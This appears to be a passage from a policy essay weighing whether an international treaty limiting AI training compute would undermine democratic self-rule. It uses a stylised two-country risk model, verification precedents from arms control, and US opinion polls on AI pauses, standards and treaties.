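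The argument about minorities gives an AI ceiling little support, for the same reason that Benhabib's argument about rights gave it little. Some provisions of the draft would even count against the ceiling, because governments would monitor researchers, who would have no independent court in which to challenge a mistake. In this respect the draft resembles the Security Council's list more than the European Court of Human Rights. A purely national ban might restrict the same researchers, but they could take their case to an American judge. An international agreement could give them the same right if its drafters included it.

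Better debate is a more promising benefit, but a body can provide it without the power to set limits. A scientific panel can assess the risks and leave every decision to national governments. The UN's new AI panel is meant to do roughly this, but no one knows yet whether it will improve national debates.

Officials often tell American voters that the country must move fast because China is moving fast, and voters have no good way to check. Inspectors, unlike a scientific panel, could let voters judge the claim for themselves by publishing how much computation each country was using for training. Under the draft, however, the Director-General would decide when the public saw detailed findings, so voters might still have to take their government's word.

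Keohane and colleagues also expect an international body to do more for democracy when well-functioning democracies dominate it. An AI body made up only of democracies would meet this condition but leave China free to train any AI system it liked. The draft's Executive Council would include China, and one of its two initial member governments would be democratic.

Another argument in the 2009 article suits AI better. Keohane and colleagues point out that sovereignty includes the power to make binding exchanges with other countries. A government gives up some freedom at home in return for influence over what foreign governments do. If China accepted the same ceiling as the United States, American voters would lose some control over American developers, but their government would gain some control over Chinese ones.

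### Two countries that endanger each other

A small example illustrates this exchange. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose AI development in country A creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would strike both A and country B. Development in B creates another 1 per cent. Each country could ban its own development. They could also agree to allow only small, monitored projects, which would create a risk of 0.1 per cent a year in each country.

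| What happens | Yearly risk from A | Yearly risk from B | Total yearly risk to A | Risk to A over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country limits AI | 1% | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| A stops alone | 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Both keep the agreement | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |

(Adding the two risks very slightly overstates the total, because both catastrophes could happen in the same year.)

On their own, A's voters can choose between a 2 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk. However well their democracy works, they cannot reach 0.2 per cent unless B also limits its development, because half of the original risk comes from B, which they do not govern.

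#### When the agreement stops being worth it

Whether the agreement is a good deal for A depends on how much it lowers the risk, what benefits of AI A gives up, and how likely B is to cheat. We can compare these by counting a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, so that each percentage point of yearly risk is an expected loss of one point a year for A. Let g be the benefits, in points, that A gives up each year under the agreement, and let c be the chance that B is secretly cheating in a given year. If B cheats, the risk from B goes back up to 1 per cent, and A loses another 2 points because B gains an economic or military lead.

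Without any limits, A loses 2 points a year. Under the agreement, its expected loss is

0.2 + 0.9c + 2c + g.

The agreement is therefore better for A than no limits when

g + 2.9c < 1.8.

| Benefits A gives up each year | Highest chance of cheating at which the agreement is still worth it |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 62% |
| 0.5 points | 45% |
| 1 point | 28% |
| 1.5 points | 10% |
| 1.8 points or more | Never worth it |

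If A gives up 1 point of benefits, it should sign when the chance that its partner will cheat is 20 per cent and refuse when it is 30 per cent. If the benefits it gives up are worth 2 points a year, it should refuse even if its partner is certain not to cheat.

B would be tempted to cheat. Suppose the agreement also reduces B's benefits by 1 point. By cheating, B would regain that point and add only 0.9 points of risk to itself, so it would gain overall even without counting any lead over A. Without inspection and some penalty, A would be unwise to assume that c is low.

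Stopping alone would be worse for A than doing nothing. A would still face a 1 per cent risk, lose 2 points because B pulled ahead, and give up its own benefits. A's voters could therefore reject a national ban and support an agreement without contradiction.

#### A choice on the menu

The example supports letting voters consider an agreement, but does not show that they should adopt one. Voters who can choose 2, 1 or 0.2 per cent have one more option than voters who can choose only 2 or 1. If they consider the terms and refuse, they govern themselves just as much as if they accept.

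An elected government may also decline to negotiate, as the Trump administration has, and voters can replace it with one that will negotiate. But if any binding limit on AI is illegitimate, whatever its terms, then no later majority could legitimately agree to one either.

The extra choice is clearest before A signs. After signing, A can return to unlimited development only by leaving the agreement, so the example assumes that a country can leave in practice as well as in law.

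A sovereigntist can object that B never ruled A. B's developers may endanger people in A, but they don't give those people orders. An asteroid can also endanger people without depriving them of self-government. On this view, the agreement makes A safer but takes away some of its self-rule.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on why self-rule matters. If it matters only because people should not have to obey officials they cannot remove, then foreign risks do not affect it, and A is trading self-rule for safety. But most people also want self-rule so that they can decide what happens to their country. For them, a law that does nothing about half of the danger gives less control than it seems to.

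### The case for staying out

In the example, A needs B's cooperation, but not necessarily a treaty or an agency. Congress could pass a training limit that applied only as long as China kept to the same one, and China could do likewise. If both governments kept their promises, Americans would get the lower risk while their own legislature wrote every rule that bound them.

Reciprocal limits without a treaty have some precedent. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. The 1934 trade law is a better model for a sovereigntist, because Congress set the bounds within which the president could exchange American concessions for foreign ones. Gartzke and Naoi point out that it was a domestic law, which also counts in favour of reciprocal AI laws.

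Reciprocal laws require each country to know what the other is doing, which can be difficult. The promises of 1991 came without inspections, so neither side could be sure the other had kept them. Reciprocal laws might work for a limit on very large data centres, which satellites and intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding. They would work less well for a limit like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where 16 advanced chips are enough to matter. A sovereigntist who prefers reciprocal laws may therefore have to accept a higher ceiling or allow some mutual inspection.

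In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue against any binding limit. They favour dialogue between countries but think it would be foolish for the United States to restrict itself. Their three main arguments concern the size of the risk, the difficulty of checking compliance and the disadvantage to the leading country.

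They believe that advocates have overstated the risk, and cite research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. That research is weak evidence about today's models, because AI systems have become much more capable since they wrote in January 2025. But they are right that an agreement is worth less if the risk is smaller. In the two-country example, suppose the true risk from each country is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. An agreement that removes nine tenths of it reduces the risk to A by only 0.18 points a year, a tenth as much as before. A would then be worse off under the agreement if it gave up even 0.2 points in benefits.

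McBride and Thierer argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and private code to check compliance, and that governments and companies would almost certainly refuse. Such a refusal would be a serious problem for a treaty requiring AI to be "safe" or "fair", because inspectors would have to study how each model behaves. Checking a compute ceiling requires less access, since much of the evidence is in chips, electricity and network traffic. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a forbidden training run from the ordinary use of existing models.

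Arms control treaties have sometimes bound illiberal countries, so critics go too far when they say that AI safety agreements never will. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, and American inspectors could check. But it also ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The two cases suggest that a country should worry less about what kind of government the other side has than about whether it can catch the other side cheating. Inspections do not guarantee that a treaty will last, however. The United States later accused Russia of violating the missile treaty and left it in 2019.

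McBride and Thierer's main reason for refusing is that the United States leads in AI, so it expects the largest benefits and would lose the most from a limit. They fear that other countries would use the time to catch up or pull ahead. In the example, suppose A leads and gives up 1.5 points a year while B gives up only 0.5. A should refuse if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 10 per cent, whereas B could accept a chance of 45 per cent. Terms that seem reasonable to China, or to a country with no frontier developers, may therefore be a bad deal for Americans.

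This is a good reason for the leader to demand stricter inspection or better terms, and perhaps to refuse if it cannot get them. But a limit that everyone obeyed might not wipe out the American lead. Countries that are behind could catch up only as far as the ceiling, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let Americans keep using existing models that exceed it. How much the United States would give up also depends on how long its lead would last without an agreement. If American models are only about seven months ahead, as the estimate Finke uses suggests, the United States may be giving up less than it thinks. It may also get worse terms if it waits until the lead has gone.

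Like the administration's arguments about innovation, these are reasons for voters to weigh, and they do not show that a treaty would be undemocratic.

### Comparing real institutions with real ones

Both sides of this debate tend to make an unfair comparison. Keohane and colleagues accuse critics of idealising national democracy, as though every law came from a well-informed majority. Gartzke and Naoi accuse Keohane and colleagues of treating international bodies as though politics happened only within countries. Both complaints are partly true. Dahl thought that actual democracies would fall far short of the democratic ideal even in the best conditions, and an international body starts farther from that ideal than a national democracy does.

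As of October 2026, the latest American safeguards on AI are the voluntary promises of the White House Accord, made without Congress. A sovereigntist might overlook this and compare a flawed agency with a Congress that has studied the danger carefully and written a sensible law. An advocate of an agreement might make the opposite mistake and compare those promises with an agency that catches every cheat, ignores every lobbyist and lowers the ceiling at exactly the right time, when a real agency would have inspectors who missed things and companies asking for exemptions.

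These mistakes can reverse the comparison in the two-country example. Suppose that A gives up 1 point of benefits and the chance that B cheats is 30 per cent. A then loses 2.07 points a year under the agreement, slightly more than the 2 points it loses with no limits. An advocate who assumes that B never cheats will put the loss under the agreement at 1.2 points and conclude that A is better off with it.

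Now suppose the chance of cheating is only 20 per cent. A loses 1.78 points under the agreement, so it should accept. But a sovereigntist who imagines that A's own legislature could cut the total risk to 0.2 per cent by giving up the same 1 point of benefits will put the loss from staying out at 1.2 points, and will reject an agreement that is better than anything A's voters can get by themselves.

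## Checking what citizens want

Sovereigntists argue on behalf of voters, so what voters think about AI matters. A treaty limiting AI would look much more like rule by outsiders if most Americans opposed any limit. If most Americans want a limit, sovereigntists have to object to who sets it rather than to the limit itself.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI development was going too fast and 8 per cent said it was going too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

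In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, adults chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down. According to an Arabic news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 14 per cent wanted to keep the present pace and 5 per cent wanted to speed up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

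Advocacy groups have asked about stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with 63 per cent of Republicans in favour.

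A ban does much worse when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, which also favours AI regulation, made voters choose between two policies at a time, and published these results in *The AI Safety Majority*:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
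| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

Voters put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. That ranking explains how a bill containing a ban can get 68 per cent support when only 21 per cent prefer a ban to standards. Voters asked about a single bill compare it with doing nothing, which most of them like least. A poll on an AI treaty would have the same weakness. Someone who would much rather have an act of Congress might still say yes to the treaty if it were the only option mentioned.

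### What people would give up to stay ahead of China

Many of the same people want the United States to lead. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the country to lead the world in developing AI. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a survey of 2,000 people, RAND asked whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win and concluded that "the answer is a resounding yes".

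In the Quinnipiac poll, as El Balad gives the results, 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81 per cent thought safety should come before staying ahead. These answers overlap a good deal, since

81 + 69 − 100 = 50,

so at least half of Americans must hold both views.

When pollsters make people choose between caution on AI and staying ahead, caution usually gets more support, but the result depends on the question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted on 3–7 April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy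 humanity, yet people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

In all these questions, America slows down and China may not, as when country A stops alone in the two-country example. The polls don't show whether someone who rejected the slowdown in the Politico poll would support a treaty that also bound China, or would reject that too because they expected China to cheat.

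There is a little evidence about how Americans see China as a partner. American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked Americans about President Trump's summit in Beijing. By 66 per cent to 12, they preferred that he seek a deal to increase economic cooperation rather than take "a hard line" that would separate the two economies. Even those it classed as China hawks preferred the deal, by 55 per cent to 24. But while younger Americans were more open than older ones to selling China less advanced chips, they still overwhelmingly rejected selling it the best ones. Americans may therefore be willing to bargain with China in general but not over AI.

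An older poll for the AI Policy Institute, which TIME reported in 2024, is more relevant. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 per cent wanted it to build one quickly and outpace China. The first group supported a worldwide limit, but one that the United States would impose on others. The poll provides little evidence of whether voters would accept a limit that others could enforce against the United States.

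### Support for guardrails and support for an enforcer

Advocates of a treaty can easily misread these polls by counting support for "guardrails" as support for an international enforcer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent of Americans thought it important that *the United States* establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed development. "Independent" probably means independent of the companies, which a federal agency or an American auditor could be.

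Pollsters rarely offer an international body as an answer. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, 28 per cent said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). About one in ten said nobody should regulate it. These answers add up to nearly 100 per cent, so the poll could not show whether any voters would have preferred a global agency.

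Americans do not much trust the alternatives to a global agency. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In another Fox News poll, 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) circulated a memo in April reporting that 53 per cent of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI.

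The Future of Life Institute surveyed people on who should decide whether developers build AI at the level of human experts or above. International scientific organisations were among the three most popular answers, with national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. This result points against the idea that people trust governments less the farther away they are, since an international agency should then do worst. Perhaps the word "scientific" attracted people more than the word "international", though. No one in the survey was choosing American and Chinese officials, whom the draft by Scher and colleagues would put in charge.

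The best American evidence on whether citizens want an international enforcer comes from a survey question about weapons. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had checked. One proposal was that the United States should work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

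Between 60 and 64 per cent of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies who ignored the ban would gain an advantage. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the supporting arguments convincing. In the end, 74 per cent favoured the treaty and its agency, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

This result makes it hard to claim that Americans reject international enforcement on principle. But a weapons ban mainly restricts armies, and most people never expect to use the weapons. A compute ceiling would restrict companies whose products people use at work, and its inspectors would enter private data centres. The two opposing arguments that the researchers describe are about civilian casualties and military disadvantage, so the survey also doesn't show how many people would change their minds after hearing the sovereignty objection.

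| What Americans supported | Share | Who would make or enforce the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI | 91% call them important | The United States |
| Independent safety standards for companies | 86% | Not specified |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | Congress and a federal agency |
| A treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | An international agency |

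### Experiments on international rules

An experiment can separate people's views on a limit from their views on who sets it. Swedish political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran the one that comes closest to testing views on an AI treaty, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war, and chose one from each pair.

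A computer randomly varied three features of each proposal: whether its purpose was people's safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote it, and whether its rules applied nationally or internationally. Because the combinations were random, a difference in how often people chose international proposals must come from the word "international" and not from something that usually goes with it.

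Across the seven countries, people chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, and international proposals only about 3 points more often than national ones. These figures slightly understate the preferences, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same level, so it could not affect the choice. In the other 57 per cent, the gap was about

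3 ÷ 0.57 = 5 points,

which means that people chose the international proposal roughly 53 times out of 100. The same calculation for safety gives about 60 times out of 100.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters for any deal between Washington and Beijing. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the pattern with research on trade, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. The pattern also fits McBride and Thierer's point that the leader in AI has the most to lose from a limit.

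The American result supports neither advocates of international limits nor sovereigntists, because it doesn't show that Americans want AI rules to be either international or national. Americans did clearly prefer government rules to rules written by technology firms, and safety to innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international AI rules by a sizeable margin, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference between international and national rules. People with more confidence in the United Nations leaned only slightly more towards international rules, so distrust of the UN does not seem to explain much of the resistance to them.

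"International level" is a very mild description of some proposals, though. It could mean a shared technical standard, and it leaves out Chinese inspectors, binding votes and closed data centres. An experiment that varies those features of an AI treaty is hard to find, if one exists. A useful one would describe the same compute ceiling to everyone and randomly vary whether China joins, what the limit costs, who inspects, whether the United States has a veto, and whether people first read Kratsios's argument that Americans' own representatives should make their laws. With 1,000 people in each version, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

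Research on existing bodies suggests the last of these could matter. Tallberg and the political scientist Lisa Dellmuth earlier tested, in survey experiments in Germany, Britain and the United States, how political messages affect people's confidence in international organisations. Criticism moved opinion more than praise did, and messages from national governments and civil society groups were more effective than those from the organisations themselves. An AI agency would start at a disadvantage if an American president called it a "globalist scheme" and only the agency answered him. Current polls therefore probably overstate the support a treaty would keep during a Senate debate, although nobody can say by how much.

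The evidence is thinner outside the United States, so advocates who say that the world's people want a treaty are mostly guessing. Finke thinks public support for limiting AI is plausible in America and Britain, but notes that there is little data for most countries.

### The midterms and the data-centre votes

Elections are better evidence of consent than polls because they give people power. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI, a federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

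The result can hardly be called a mandate for any of this. Four days before the vote, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But a voter can hold that opinion and choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A new Senate majority is also still well short of the two thirds a treaty needs.

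Some voters did decide an AI-related question directly. Landes, relying on a count that Tom's Hardware cited, reports roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres and says that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Supporters of the restrictive measures worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Opposition to data centres is common elsewhere too. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March, 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them.

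These votes are weak evidence about treaties because they were about local data centres. A data centre that only runs existing models may be as loud as one that trains a new frontier model, but a treaty might permit the first and forbid the second. A voter who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may be happy for the company to train the same model in another state. Her neighbour may fear superintelligence and still vote for the data centre because of the tax revenue. The towns that held votes are also not a random sample of the country.

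The measures show that Americans are willing and able to restrict part of the AI industry through ordinary local democracy. A sovereigntist could fairly cite them as an example of self-rule, but neither side can treat them as a vote on a global limit on AI.

### Agreeing with a rule and making it

The polls suggest that a law slowing frontier AI or requiring safety tests would not go against majority opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the current American approach, which relies on innovation, private self-regulation and national rules, is the least consistent with what people want, including Americans. The administration therefore has a weak case if it says that limits on AI would be unpopular. It is much less certain whether Americans would support a particular treaty, because pollsters have barely asked them.

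People also know too little to judge the terms from a short question. In the seven-country survey, only 23 per cent of the 14,239 respondents correctly answered all three simple factual questions about AI, including one that asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI company. Very few of the rest could have an informed view on whether a ceiling should be 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. The same is true of most domestic laws, which is one reason people elect representatives to read them.

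The sovereigntist's deeper reply is that self-rule means making law through representatives, not happening to agree with a law that someone else made. Suppose an international agency lowered the training ceiling and 80 per cent of Americans approved. Like a popular dictator's subjects, they would have the rule they wanted, but they could not have refused it and could not repeal it if they later changed their minds.

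This reply is right that a favourable poll cannot authorise a treaty, but by the same reasoning an unfavourable poll cannot make a properly ratified treaty illegitimate.

Public opinion also changes while an agreement is in force. Support for the treaty on autonomous weapons fell from 81 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in 2025. That is still a large majority, but it would not be after a few more years of decline at that rate. Such changes are a practical reason to give a limit an end date or a usable way to withdraw.

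Some advocates of a ban accept that public consent matters, but require it only for lifting the ban, not for starting it. For example, the 2025 statement on superintelligence, signed by people as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, calls for a prohibition that governments would not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A later majority that wanted superintelligence would therefore have to wait until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.
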